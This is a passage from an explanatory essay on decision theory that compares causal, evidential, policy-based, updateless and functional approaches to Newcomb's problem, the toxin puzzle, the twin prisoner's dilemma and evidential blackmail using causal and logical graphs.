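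action ← innards → prediction

action → payoff ← prediction

The predictor scanned the circuitry, so circuitry that leads to one-boxing also leads to a full box, and this agent takes one box. An agent that sets the output of the abstract algorithm it carries out has a graph of the same shape:

action ← output of the algorithm → prediction

action → payoff ← prediction

It takes one box too. The two larger graphs can lead to different choices if there is a similar machine that has had no physical contact with the agent. Setting the agent's circuitry wouldn't affect that machine, but setting the output of an algorithm they share would.

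According to a reply in the comments, the node being set has no parents in any of these graphs because the intervention would cut the arrows from them anyway. An agent therefore has to treat the node it sets as uncorrelated with everything that isn't downstream of it. Intervening further upstream still cuts arrows, but at an earlier node. Another commenter imagines a predictor that looks only at a coloured dot on the agent's forehead. A red dot has always occurred with a mental dysfunction that makes people answer "one box" to every question.

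prediction ← dot ← dysfunction → innards → action

Intervening on the innards removes the arrow from the dysfunction to the innards, but doesn't change the dot. The commenter thinks that all three agents would take both boxes in this case and would be right to do so.

### Spohn's reflexive graphs

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn was a committed two-boxer from the 1970s. Two-boxers often say that they end up poorer only because the game rewards irrationality, but Spohn came to find this reply self-pitying. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

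He begins with an ordinary decision model that follows two principles. First, the model contains no probabilities for the agent's own acts. She may be able to predict what she will do, but the prediction follows from her intention and plays no part in forming it. Second, nothing in the graph causes her act. This follows from the first principle, because giving the act a parent would require a probability for the act given each value of the parent. The model therefore has a separate probability distribution over the other variables for each act, instead of one distribution over all the variables. These are the distributions that the do-operator produces, and they make the act independent of anything it doesn't affect.

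According to *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, a later post on the same forum, the philosopher Marion Ledwig cites Spohn for the first principle and rejects one-boxing, as the principle seems to require. Spohn keeps both principles but still recommends one-boxing.

He thinks the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983, makes the point more clearly than Newcomb's problem. A scientist offers the agent $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she has formed the intention to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours and do no lasting harm. A brain scan shows whether she has the intention, and the reward depends only on the scan, so she can keep the money without drinking anything. An ordinary graph of her situation has two unconnected parts:

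drinking → illness

scan → reward

By noon, she can't gain anything by drinking. She knows this in advance, so it seems she can't intend to drink, and the scan will show that she doesn't.

This graph leaves out the intention. Spohn adds a node for the agent's decision situation, by which he means the beliefs and desires that lead her to a particular intention. This node is the only direct cause of her act. He calls a graph that contains one "reflexive", because the agent is now considering her own deliberation as a cause among others. If she makes up her mind only at noon, the new node changes nothing:

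decision → drinking → illness

scan → reward

But the scientist asked her to decide before midnight. If she does, her decision is a common cause of the scan result and the drinking:

reward ← scan ← decision → drinking → illness

Suppose the scan is never wrong and the illness is as bad as losing $1,000. Deciding to drink is then worth $9,000 and deciding not to is worth nothing, so she should decide to drink. At noon she drinks without reconsidering.

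Spohn also wants an ordinary model in which the agent chooses an act, so he removes the decision node again. Removing a node from a causal graph usually means adding arrows to account for the correlations it produced or transmitted. If C lies on a chain A → C → B, removing it leaves A → B. If C is a common cause of A and B, removing it leaves an arrow from the earlier of the two to the later one. The scan comes before the drinking, so this rule would give an arrow from the scan to the drinking. CDT then cuts all arrows into the act, which would delete the new arrow and restore the graph in which drinking is pointless. If the scan had come after the drinking, the arrow would have pointed from the drinking to the scan, and CDT would not have cut it.

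The timing of the scan shouldn't make this difference, Spohn argues, when the decision causes both events either way. He therefore makes the arrow run from the act to the other effect of the decision in every case, even if that means running backwards in time:

reward ← scan ← drinking → illness

He calls this a "shadow arrow". It stands for the common cause that he has removed, not for backward causation. Newcomb's problem works in the same way. The reflexive graph has the decision as a common cause of the act and the prediction, and the reduced graph has an arrow from the act to the prediction:

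prediction ← decision → act

prediction ← act

The reduced graph is the simpler network that MacDermott and colleagues gave for the problem, on which the ordinary CDT formula favours one box.

The shadow arrow in Spohn's reduced graph is a misleading guide to interventions on the act, because the prediction would not change if somebody pushed the agent's hand towards one box. One might object that Spohn has simply stipulated the arrow's direction. But the reduced graph is only meant as shorthand for the full graph, which has no such arrows and already favours one box if the agent can set her decision. The more important question is whether the full graph is accurate.

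Eells also gave the decision its own node, and he concluded that the agent should take both boxes. In his graph, some unknown factor influences both the decision and the prediction:

prediction ← unknown factor → decision → act

An agent who knows her decision learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. Spohn accepts this reasoning but thinks the decision itself could be the common cause. He compares two cases in which smoking is harmless. In the first, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and he agrees with other causal theorists that a person who wants to smoke should do so. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer, but not through smoking. He says a rational person would then not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

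The second story works only if the desire responds to reasons, and many desires don't. Decisions are supposed to respond to reasons, so Newcomb's problem may fit the story better than the smoking case does. Both graphs contain only physical arrows and can account for the predictor's record. The right graph depends on whether the predictor detected the decision or something that led to it.

### Deciding before the prediction

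A decision can influence the prediction only if it comes first. In the toxin puzzle, the agent hears the offer before the scan, but in Newcomb's problem she usually learns about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and that deliberating only shows her this commitment. He compares it to the belief that no polar bears live in Africa, which most people hold without having thought about it. He concedes that being decided in this way sounds strange and that it may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though not of the toxin puzzle.

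Other people often react to what someone has decided before she acts on it. In the research proposal *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, Spohn observes that our states of mind affect nature almost entirely through our actions, whereas people also respond to what we say and to our gestures, faces and emotions. He thinks that to commit oneself is to let others see that one has decided early. This makes it plausible that decisions have effects of their own, but not that an agent has already decided about a game she has never heard of.

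Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, objects that such an agent isn't deciding to take one box. Everyone agrees that an agent who knows about the game beforehand and can bind herself to one-boxing should do so. Her later self will then carry out the plan like an automaton. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent might end up taking one box this way, but could never rationally decide to do so in front of the boxes.

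If she doesn't know about the game beforehand, she would have to bind herself just in case, and Schwarz sees no general reason to think that this would leave her better off. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon offers the usual two boxes but has put the million in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to two-box in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. Someone disposed to one-box in the original problem gets $1,000, and someone disposed to two-box gets $1,001,000. If an agent will face one of the two games and neither predictor makes mistakes, a one-boxing disposition is better only if the original game is at least slightly more likely than Newcomb's Revenge.

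A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that people often reward others for a trustworthy character, while demons who punish it are rare. Schwarz answers that real people care about integrity and about each other, so fewer everyday situations have the structure of Newcomb's problem than it seems. In any case, an argument from how often each kind of situation occurs can only show that the disposition is useful, and Spohn needs the stronger claim that the agent already has it because she is rational.

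In the toxin puzzle, the agent knows everything in time, so the objection has to be that she will reconsider at noon. Spohn replies that someone who expects to decide again hasn't yet decided. People often carry out plans they made the night before, or settle a holiday months ahead, but their reasons usually still hold when the time comes. The reason for drinking the toxin expires at midnight, and Spohn assumes that a rational agent can stick to her decision anyway.

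The toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem each involve one decision and one act. Spohn said in 2012 that nobody knew the right rule for agents who will decide several times and whose beliefs and desires may change in between. *Reflective choice* (Spohn 2025) proposes a rule based on the agent's own assessment of which changes would be favourable. For example, according to Spohn's research proposal, most people would say that learning usually improves one's point of view and that addiction worsens it.

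### Choosing a policy

Barnett proposes a similar theory in which the upstream node is the agent's policy, a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. The theory, policy-based CDT, uses this formula:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(policy = πₐ)) × U(o)

Here πₐ means "be the kind of agent who does a in this problem". An agent with this policy is certain to do a. The graph of Newcomb's problem is the same as for ordinary CDT, with arrows from the policy to both the act and the prediction. The only difference is that the agent sets the policy node instead of the act node. Barnett believes the theory is equivalent to Spohn's but easier to apply, because one can read the recommended act from the name of the policy.

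Barnett argues that agents control their policies and not only their acts, because people choose one box or two on principle, and the same principle would apply in other problems. Someone free to choose an act in every problem is thereby free to choose a policy, which is just a collection of such choices. A causal theorist can accept this and still deny that the choice affects anything in the past. Barnett finds it incoherent to suppose both that an agent's choice will match her original source code and that she has no influence over that code. The causal theorist will answer that the match is only a correlation and that the code existed before the choice.

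Choosing a policy may also seem to commit an agent to plans that she has already failed to follow. Suppose that a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to her. If she preregistered last year, she gets a $100 discount, but she can't remember whether she did. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. Joining without having preregistered loses $50. If p is her probability of having preregistered, joining is worth

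p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

so she should join only if p is at least one half. A theory that told her to act out the best overall plan would recommend joining even if she had almost certainly not preregistered.

Barnett avoids this by counting two policies as different only if they disagree about the present act. "Join" then covers agents who preregistered and agents who did not, and p stays the same whether she joins or not. Barnett argues that an agent who is uncertain about a past act can't also treat it as part of the policy she is now choosing. Counting policies this way gives the right answer, but the modeller has to decide how much of the agent's life a policy covers before using the formula.

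### Mechanised graphs

MacDermott and colleagues have a systematic way to add policies to any causal graph. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable V has exactly one extra parent, its mechanism, whose value sets the probabilities P(V | ordinary parents of V). In Cheryl's graph, the mechanism of the migraine would be two probabilities, 90% with the potassium deficiency and 10% without it. The mechanism of a decision is a decision rule, which gives the agent's act for each thing she might observe. Her policy consists of the rules for all her decisions, so if she makes only one decision, the policy and the rule are the same.

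Newcomb's problem then no longer needs a vague "predisposition". The way the predictor makes its forecast depends on the agent's rule:

rule → decision → payoff

rule → forecasting mechanism → prediction → payoff

As with the predisposition, intervening on the decision does not change the prediction, while intervening on the rule changes both the decision and the prediction.

The two interventions correspond to different experiments. To estimate the effects of acts, researchers could find agents similar to the one deciding and randomly assign each to take one box or two, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. To estimate the effects of rules, they could randomly assign each agent a decision rule and let the predictor respond to it. If the predictor is as good as its record suggests, two-boxers would end up $1,000 richer on average in the first experiment, and one-boxers would end up $979,000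 richer on average in the second. Both experiments measure ordinary physical effects, so their results can't show which experiment is relevant to someone facing the boxes.

### Transparent boxes

In the original problem, the agent sees nothing informative before she chooses, so choosing a rule amounts to choosing an act. The difference matters when both boxes are transparent. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, the predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if she saw it was full. The prediction is again right 99% of the time. A rule now has to specify one choice for when the second box is full and one for when it is empty, so there are four possible rules.

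| If the box is full | If it is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

For the top row, the box is full with probability 99%, and otherwise the agent takes the $1,000:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

An agent who always takes both boxes finds the million only when the predictor has made a mistake:

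0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The wording of the predictor's task is important. In some versions of the story, the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box, with no mention of what she sees. An agent who follows the rule in the bottom row can then make every prediction wrong. If she sees the million, she takes both boxes, and if she doesn't, she takes one. No predictor could be 99% accurate about her, so the story contradicts itself. The graph has a matching fault, because the prediction influences the decision through what she sees, and the decision is supposed to determine the prediction:

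prediction → decision → prediction

Dropping the causal language doesn't help. For this agent, it can't even be true as a matter of statistics that the box is usually full when she takes one and empty when she takes both. Christopher Meacham, another philosopher who has defended choosing by policy, excludes such rules by stipulation. MacDermott and colleagues instead make the prediction depend on the rule:

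rule → prediction → decision ← rule

This graph has no loop. The predictor considers what the contrary agent would do on seeing a full box, correctly concludes that she would take both, and leaves the box empty. She then takes the empty box and gets nothing. Her choice doesn't contradict the prediction, which was about what she would do if the box were full.

### Ignoring what one has seen

Suppose the agent sees the million. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, and EDT now does too, because her choice can't be evidence about something she can already see. Agents who follow either theory therefore average only $11,000, and would gladly have bound themselves in advance to take only the one box if it was full.

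Setting the rule instead of the act doesn't change this if the agent still conditions on what she sees. Given that the box is full, a rule of taking one box yields $1,000,000 and a rule of taking both yields $1,001,000. Ignoring what she sees while still setting the act doesn't change it either, because the dominance argument applies whatever the probability that the box is full. MacDermott and colleagues explain that she has to both set the rule and ignore what she sees to act as she would have bound herself to act.

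| | One box if full | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the act, knows the box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Sets the act, ignores what she sees | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| Sets the rule, knows the box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Sets the rule, ignores what she sees | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Theories that make both changes are called updateless. The agent uses what she has seen when she applies her rule, but not when she compares rules. An updateless version of CDT takes one box here with an entirely physical graph.

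The obvious objection is that she is giving up $1,000 that she can see, for the sake of a risk that she knows has passed. Barnett discusses a starker case, the Curious Benefactor. A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. On heads, he pays the agent $1 million if he predicts that she would have given him $5 on tails. On tails, he asks her for the $5. The coin lands tails, and he explains the game and asks for the money. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. If the agent instead treats the coin as still random when she compares policies, paying is much better:

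Pay: 0.5 × (−$5) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50

Refuse: $0

Barnett thinks the agent should pay, and considers the worry that a fraud could exploit her by tossing the coin until it landed tails. Barnett replies that this would be a different problem, in which the theory would recommend refusing because no policy could win the million. But Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for paying in the original case, and relies on another example to show that ignoring an observation can be useful.

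In that example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver whose car has broken down in the desert at night promises a stranger a large reward for taking her home, but she can't lie convincingly. If she follows CDT or EDT, she will see no reason to pay once she is home, so she can't make the promise sincerely. An updateless agent can, because she compares policies without taking into account that she will already be safe when she pays. The example is easier to accept than the Curious Benefactor because the driver who pays has been rescued, while the agent who hands over $5 after the coin lands tails knows she will never get anything for it.

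Updateless theorists also disagree about how much evidence an agent should ignore. Barnett has her disregard only what she has observed since her policy came into existence. Meacham has her use the probabilities she should have had before she had any evidence. Barnett objects that these probabilities are hard to specify, and that the reasoning in Newcomb's problem requires the agent to consider an earlier time, not to discard everything she knows.

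### Where the policy is

On Barnett's view, an agent needs to know when her policy came into existence to know what to ignore. She also needs to know where it is, because it has to be a physical thing that can influence a predictor. Barnett identifies it with the earliest physical system that faithfully implements her decision procedure. For an AI, this is its original source code, even if somebody first wrote it on a napkin, and for a human it is some collection of neurons.

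Without a restriction like this, the policy node could be almost anything in the agent's past. If determinism is true, the first state of the universe settled what she would do, and a theory that let her intervene on any sufficient cause of her act would let her intervene on that state. Barnett excludes that state because it doesn't implement the agent's decision procedure. For the same reason, an AI can intervene on its code but not on the researcher who wrote the code.

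It is harder to say which parts of a brain belong to the policy. In the smoking lesion case, if the lesion counts as part of the agent's policy, setting the policy also sets the lesion, and the theory recommends not smoking, which Barnett considers irrational. The lesion seems more like an outside influence on the policy, but Barnett concedes that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary". The same question arises for the dysfunction behind the red dot.

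Even when the boundary is clear, the theory can give different advice to two agents with identical code. Barnett imagines a professor who writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard. Two students copy it exactly into separate machines, which then play a game in which each chooses whether to cooperate with the other. The writing on the whiteboard is the policy node, which influences both machines, so each can treat the other's choice as an effect of its own policy.

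Now suppose the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the two students, working separately, happen to write the same algorithm. The instruction doesn't implement a decision procedure, so each machine's policy comes from its own student's design. In this graph, an agent that sets its own policy leaves the other machine's policy unchanged, just as rewiring the calculator on Mars would not change the display on Venus.

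## Intervening on the output of a computation

The two students' machines run the same algorithm, so they make the same choice whenever they get the same input. A graph of physical policies can't represent this, because each machine has its own policy and no arrow connects the two. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), add a variable for the output of the shared algorithm, with an arrow to each machine's choice. The agent sets that variable instead of her act or her physical policy. Such a graph is a logical graph, because some of its arrows run from the output of a computation to the physical events that carry it out.

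### Two additions to the causal graph

TDT starts from ordinary causal graphs and adds nodes for the outputs of computations, such as the product that the two calculators display. It then treats the agent's decision as one of those outputs.

Yudkowsky distinguishes computations from algorithms. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, whose output depends on the number it receives, while 678 × 987 is a computation, which has its inputs filled in and has the same output wherever anyone carries it out. An agent who follows one algorithm in two different situations therefore carries out two computations, and her graph needs a node for each.

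Nobody can observe a computation node directly. People can learn the product of two numbers only by looking at something physical, such as a calculator's display or their own working on paper, and the node has an arrow to each of these.

The agent's decision needs a node with its own causes because decisions have causes, and people rely on this whenever they predict one another. Experimenters also rely on it when they randomize. Someone testing whether wetting a pavement affects the chance of rain should toss a coin to decide when to pour the water. If she chose the time herself, she might wait for the rain to stop, and her decision would then be correlated with the weather.

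Yudkowsky makes the decision the output of a computation because the same computation might take place elsewhere, as it does when the predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m. and runs the copy:

Andy's choice ← Andy at 7 a.m. → copy's choice → box

Andy's choice ← output of Andy's deliberation → copy's choice

An observer who is 60% confident that the deliberation ends in one-boxing should also be 60% confident that the box holds the million. Andy can use the same graph and probabilities for himself. Yudkowsky contrasts him with Bob, a causal theorist who has watched the predictor succeed a thousand times. Bob confidently infers what is in other players' boxes from their choices, but on his own turn he evaluates his options with a graph in which his choice has no causes.

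Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, argues that the common cause must be logical. Suppose an agent has inspected her own code and the predictor's, neither choice influences the other, and she has found nothing else that explains why they match. The Markov condition then requires an unobserved common cause, and the only thing she hasn't observed is the output of her computation. Yudkowsky invites readers to find another graph that fits the same facts. One could also give up the Markov condition for agents who can't work out everything their beliefs imply, but those agents would then need another way to calculate what follows from a choice.

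### Setting the output

The procedure in the 2009 post has four steps:

1. Condition on everything known about the starting state of the computation, including the agent's code, beliefs and desires.
2. Choose a possible act, set the output of the computation to that act, and cut the arrows into the output.
3. Recalculate everything downstream of the output, including things the agent already knows.
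4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other act, and take the act with the best expected result.

As a formula, where □→ means "if this were so, that would be so":

EU(a) = Σₒ P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of the universe) × U(o)

The first step includes the tickle defence, because a desire for gum that the agent has noticed is part of the starting state.

The cut in the second step prevents a mistake in reasoning. Suppose an agent has seven acts, worth 1 to 7 units in order, and knows that she always picks the best one. While considering the sixth act, she might reason that if she picked it, it would have to be at least as good as the seventh, and so worth at least 7, although it is worth 6. She would be inferring the reasons for the output from the output itself, and cutting the arrows into the output blocks that inference.

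The third step matters for Parfit's stranded driver, who is already safe at home when she decides whether to pay. On Yudkowsky's procedure, the rescue is downstream of her computation because the stranger predicted its output. If the output had been "don't pay", he would have left her in the desert. She therefore pays, even if she made no commitment beforehand.

The procedure also explains how someone can chew gum and take only one box. Suppose the agent can't observe her own desires. In Yudkowsky's graph of the gum case, the gene influences which of two computations a person carries out but not the output of either, just as choosing which sum to enter into a calculator doesn't change the answer to either sum. Setting the carriers' output to "don't chew" leaves the number of carriers unchanged and raises their death rate from 89% to 99%. For an agent who thinks she has a 50% chance of being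 a carrier, this adds 5 percentage points to her own risk. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the prediction is downstream of the output, so changing the output changes what is in the box.

The gum example is somewhat contrived. Yudkowsky notes that if everyone used CDT, they would all chew gum after reading the research, and chewing would no longer be evidence of anything. To keep the correlation, he has to suppose that carriers and non-carriers make decisions differently.

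### How FDT restates the procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give FDT a formula similar in form to CDT's, although they regard the theory as genuinely new. If x is what the agent has observed, the two formulas are:

CDT: EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(act = a), x) × U(o)

FDT: EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(FDT(x) = a)) × U(o)

FDT(x) is the output of the agent's decision procedure when its input is x. In the full formula, the inputs also include the agent's probabilities and graph. The procedure can use a model that contains a variable for the procedure's own output without circularity, because the model needs only a name for the output, not its value. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build structures that accurately describe themselves.

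The formulas also treat observations differently. A causal agent conditions on what she sees, whereas a functional agent uses it to select which node to set. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, the functional agent's graph has one node for her procedure's output on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty one. If she sees the million, she sets the "full" node, but she doesn't assume that the box would have been full whichever value she gave the node. If she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, setting the "full" node to one box is worth $990,010 and setting it to both is worth $11,000, the same as for an updateless agent who sets her physical decision rule. She therefore takes only the million, even though she can see the extra $1,000.

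Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that the arrows represent "subjunctive dependence". Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function. Ordinary causation is a special case. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays would have written something different if the display had been different. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

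In the original Newcomb's problem, the logical graph has the same shape as the graph with a predisposition:

act ← output of the procedure → prediction

Setting the computation's output gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. To see what the computation node adds, we need a case where setting the physical policy and setting the logical output lead to different choices.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

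Two identical, deterministic programs each have to cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, each knows that the other is identical, and each cares only about its own payoff.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

In the physical graph, neither act influences the other:

agent's act → agent's payoff ← twin's act

Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. Setting the agent's act leaves p unchanged.

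Cooperate: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

Defect: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever the twin does, so two causal agents both defect and get 1 each. In the logical graph, one output determines both acts:

agent's act ← output of the program → twin's act

Setting the output to "cooperate" gives the agent a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" gives a payoff of 1. The agent cooperates for selfish reasons, because neither setting can give it the payoff of 3 on this graph.

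Soares and Fallenstein object that the causal calculation relies on outcomes that can't occur, in which one program cooperates and its exact copy defects. Many causal theorists, including Lewis, Gibbard and Harper, accept that calculation and think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a programmer who can alter one of the programs after the copying should make it defect, since the other will be unaffected. But a programmer writing the code that both will run should make it cooperate. The causal agent deliberates as if it were the altered copy, whereas the functional agent deliberates as if it were choosing the code for both.

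MacDermott and colleagues trace the disagreement to an ambiguity in the phrase "changing my policy". A causal model has to specify, for each variable, how one would measure it and what would count as setting it. Suppose both programs come from the same source code, which a compiler turns into a working policy for each of them. Changing the agent's policy could mean altering the result of the compilation in its own machine. The twin's policy then stays as it was:

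agent's act ← agent's policy ← source code → twin's policy → twin's act

Or it could mean changing how that source code compiles everywhere. The twin's policy then changes too:

agent's act ← agent's policy → twin's policy → twin's act

The second graph represents logical dependence. The agent's policy does not physically influence its twin's, and MacDermott and colleagues note that one could equally draw the influence as mutual. They draw the arrow from the agent's policy to its twin's because they are modelling the situation from the agent's point of view.

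Choosing a policy instead of an act is therefore not enough to make the agent cooperate. In the physical graph, an agent that sets its own compiled policy still gains 1 by defecting. Barnett's theory lets the agent set the source code when both machines descend from the same original, and it could then cooperate without logical arrows. The agent needs a logical graph when the programs match but have no common original, as with the two students who happened to write the same algorithm.

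Yudkowsky and Soares give a human version with larger prizes, in which the agent and her psychological twin reason the same way. Human twins would rarely be exact copies, however, and if the twin only usually matches the agent, the graph also has to represent the mismatches.

### Evidential blackmail

EDT also favours cooperating with a twin, because an agent's own cooperation is strong evidence that the twin will cooperate. But Soares and Fallenstein designed a case in which EDT and FDT give different advice. This difference suggests that logical graphs do more than restore the correlations that CDT ignores.

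An AI that trades on the stock market hears a rumour about the head of a company it has invested in. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who never lies finds out whether there is a scandal, and also predicts, without error, whether the AI would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. She sends the message in just two cases:

- there is no scandal, and the AI would pay
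- there is a scandal, and the AI would refuse.

The message explains all this, without saying which case has occurred, and asks for the $100 million.

Suppose the message arrives. If the AI pays, it can infer that there is no scandal and that it loses only $100 million. If it refuses, it can infer that there is a scandal and that it loses $150 million. An AI that follows EDT therefore pays. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal, and because the researcher knows that this AI would pay, she can collect the money whenever there is no scandal. The average losses are:

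Pays: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

Refuses: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

An evidential theorist can correctly reply that among AIs that receive the message, those that pay end up $50 million better off than those that refuse. But this is only because the researcher writes to the two kinds of AI in different circumstances. An AI that would refuse receives the message only when it has already lost $150 million.

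Knowing its own inclinations helped the evidential AI in the gum case, but it doesn't help here, because nothing influences both the scandal and the AI's willingness to pay. The two become correlated when the AI learns that the message has arrived, because both influence whether the researcher sends it. The message is a collider, like the fallen front door in the crystal ball case.

A causal AI refuses. If q is its probability of a scandal after reading the message, it expects to lose $150 million × q if it refuses and $100 million more if it pays. A functional AI refuses too, using this graph:

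scandal → message ← output of the procedure

message → payment ← output of the procedure

Setting the output to "pay" changes when the researcher sends the message, but no arrow leads from the output to the scandal. The probability of a scandal therefore stays at 0.4%, and the AI compares an average loss of $100.2 million if it pays with $0.6 million if it refuses. A logical graph keeps only some of the correlations between an act and the rest of the world. Here it includes the link between the AI's procedure and the researcher's prediction but leaves out the one between paying and avoiding a scandal.

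Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version about a house with termites, in which causal and functional agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. Suppose both receive the letter, refuse and find that they have termites. The causal agent thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and would have lost the money as well, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The functional agent thinks that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and never sent the letter.

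### Six decision theories

So far, these theories have differed in whether the agent conditions or intervenes, which graph she uses, and what she does with her observations. MacDermott and colleagues organise the options into six theories. "Updateful" theories, unlike updateless ones, evaluate acts in the light of what the agent has observed. With U for the agent's utility and E for an average weighted by probability, the formulas are:

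Updateful: E[U | act, observations] or E[U | do(act), observations]

Updateless: E[U | rule] or E[U | do(rule)]

Evidential theories use the formulas without "do". Causal and functional theories use the others, on a physical graph and a logical graph respectively.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
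| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Only updatelessness makes a difference when the boxes are transparent. It makes no difference against a twin, because the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing. In that case, only the two theories that intervene on a physical graph defect.

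Updateless EDT gives the same advice as FDT in every column. It also refuses to pay the blackmailer, because the average loss is $100.2 million given a rule of paying and $0.6 million given a rule of refusing. MacDermott and colleagues think that the two theories disagree only about problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, and that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. Updateless EDT would be simpler to use, because the agent needs to know only how rules correlate with outcomes, not what a computation's output influences. This seriously challenges the claim that a good decision theory needs logical graphs. Functional theorists can answer that correlations alone don't explain why a predictor should count and a gene should not.

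MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier discussion of updateful FDT. In their version, choosing an act logically affects the agent's rule, so they reverse the arrow between the rule and the act. They expect it to disagree with EDT about blackmail, but whether it does depends on the order of operations, as it did with the crystal ball. If the AI first updates on the message and then sets its act, the probability of a scandal is the same for both acts, and the AI gains nothing by paying. If it sets its act first and then conditions on the message, which is the usual way to read the formula, paying implies, as before, that there is no scandal, so the AI pays.

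### What the new nodes stand for

Yudkowsky draws arrows from a node for 678 × 987 to the displays of two calculators. The node represents the agent's uncertainty about the product, and the arrows describe how that uncertainty behaves. He warns against reading them as a claim that a number changes the physical world. The uncertainty behaves much like uncertainty about a physical cause. The agent can infer the product from one display and the other display from the product, and once she knows the product, she learns nothing more about either display by seeing the other.

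Yudkowsky adds that fundamental physics doesn't mention calculators either, but we can make good predictions using a graph with a node for a calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise take no position on whether computations exist as abstract objects. They also say that a one-boxer needn't believe in signals that travel back in time, only that it makes no sense to imagine her procedure giving a different output while an accurate prediction of it stays the same.

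If the nodes represent uncertainty, they are easier to accept, but it is harder to see why an agent should set one. Someone can use the product to infer one calculator's display from another's without thinking she controls multiplication. Yudkowsky accepts that using his graphs doesn't commit anyone to TDT. A causal theorist could add the computation node, use it to predict what other people will find in their boxes, and still intervene on her act rather than on the computation in her own case. That would cut the arrow from the output to her act and leave the prediction unchanged, so two-boxing would again be $1,000 better.

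Yudkowsky objects that the causal agent would be imagining one computation with two different outputs, one in her own head and another in the predictor's copy, which she knows is as impossible as two working calculators disagreeing about a product. But a timeless agent also imagines impossible things, since her computation has only one possible output and any other output she considers is logically impossible. Yudkowsky concedes this, but says the timeless agent doesn't yet know which outputs are impossible, whereas the causal agent can see the contradiction in advance.

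Experiments can't settle the matter, because an agent observes the results only of the choice she makes. Yudkowsky still sees an advantage for TDT. A timeless agent who took both boxes once, out of curiosity, would find the $1,000 she had predicted for that choice. A causal agent who is sure that the opaque box is empty expects to get nothing by taking it alone. If she tried it once and the predictor foresaw this, she would find $1 million. A causal theorist would propose a different test, in which someone the predictor doesn't know about reaches in and presses the button for one box. The causal agent would then get nothing, as she expected.

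Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal theorists can't object to impossible suppositions, because CDT relies on them too. In a deterministic world, a physical agent can perform only one act, yet to use CDT she must imagine performing the others. If she can't "control" the output of a function because it has only one possible value, then she can't control her act either. A causal theorist can answer that the two impossibilities are of different kinds. A world in which she acts differently may require a different past or different laws of nature, but it contains no contradiction. It is contradictory to suppose that a fixed procedure with fixed inputs has a different output, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. A functional theorist therefore needs some other way to say what would follow if the output were different.

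## Deciding what else changes with a computation's output

A functional agent supposes that her decision procedure has a certain output and works out what would follow. The connections between that output and other events were given in the examples so far: the twin ran the same program, and the predictor knew what the program would do. A real agent has to find these connections herself, and nobody has a general method for doing so.

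Soares and Fallenstein explain the difficulty using a graphical version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The agent starts with a graph that has both physical and logical arrows and a node for her own algorithm. As in TDT, she sets this node to each option in turn, but here the options are policies. She adopts the policy with the highest expected utility.

These steps are straightforward once the modeller has the graph. For CDT, she already has to group transistors or neurons into a single action. For graphical UDT, she must also separate algorithms from the machines that run them, find every other place where the agent's algorithm is running, and decide how its output affects all the other algorithms in the world.

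### Recognising an algorithm in different code

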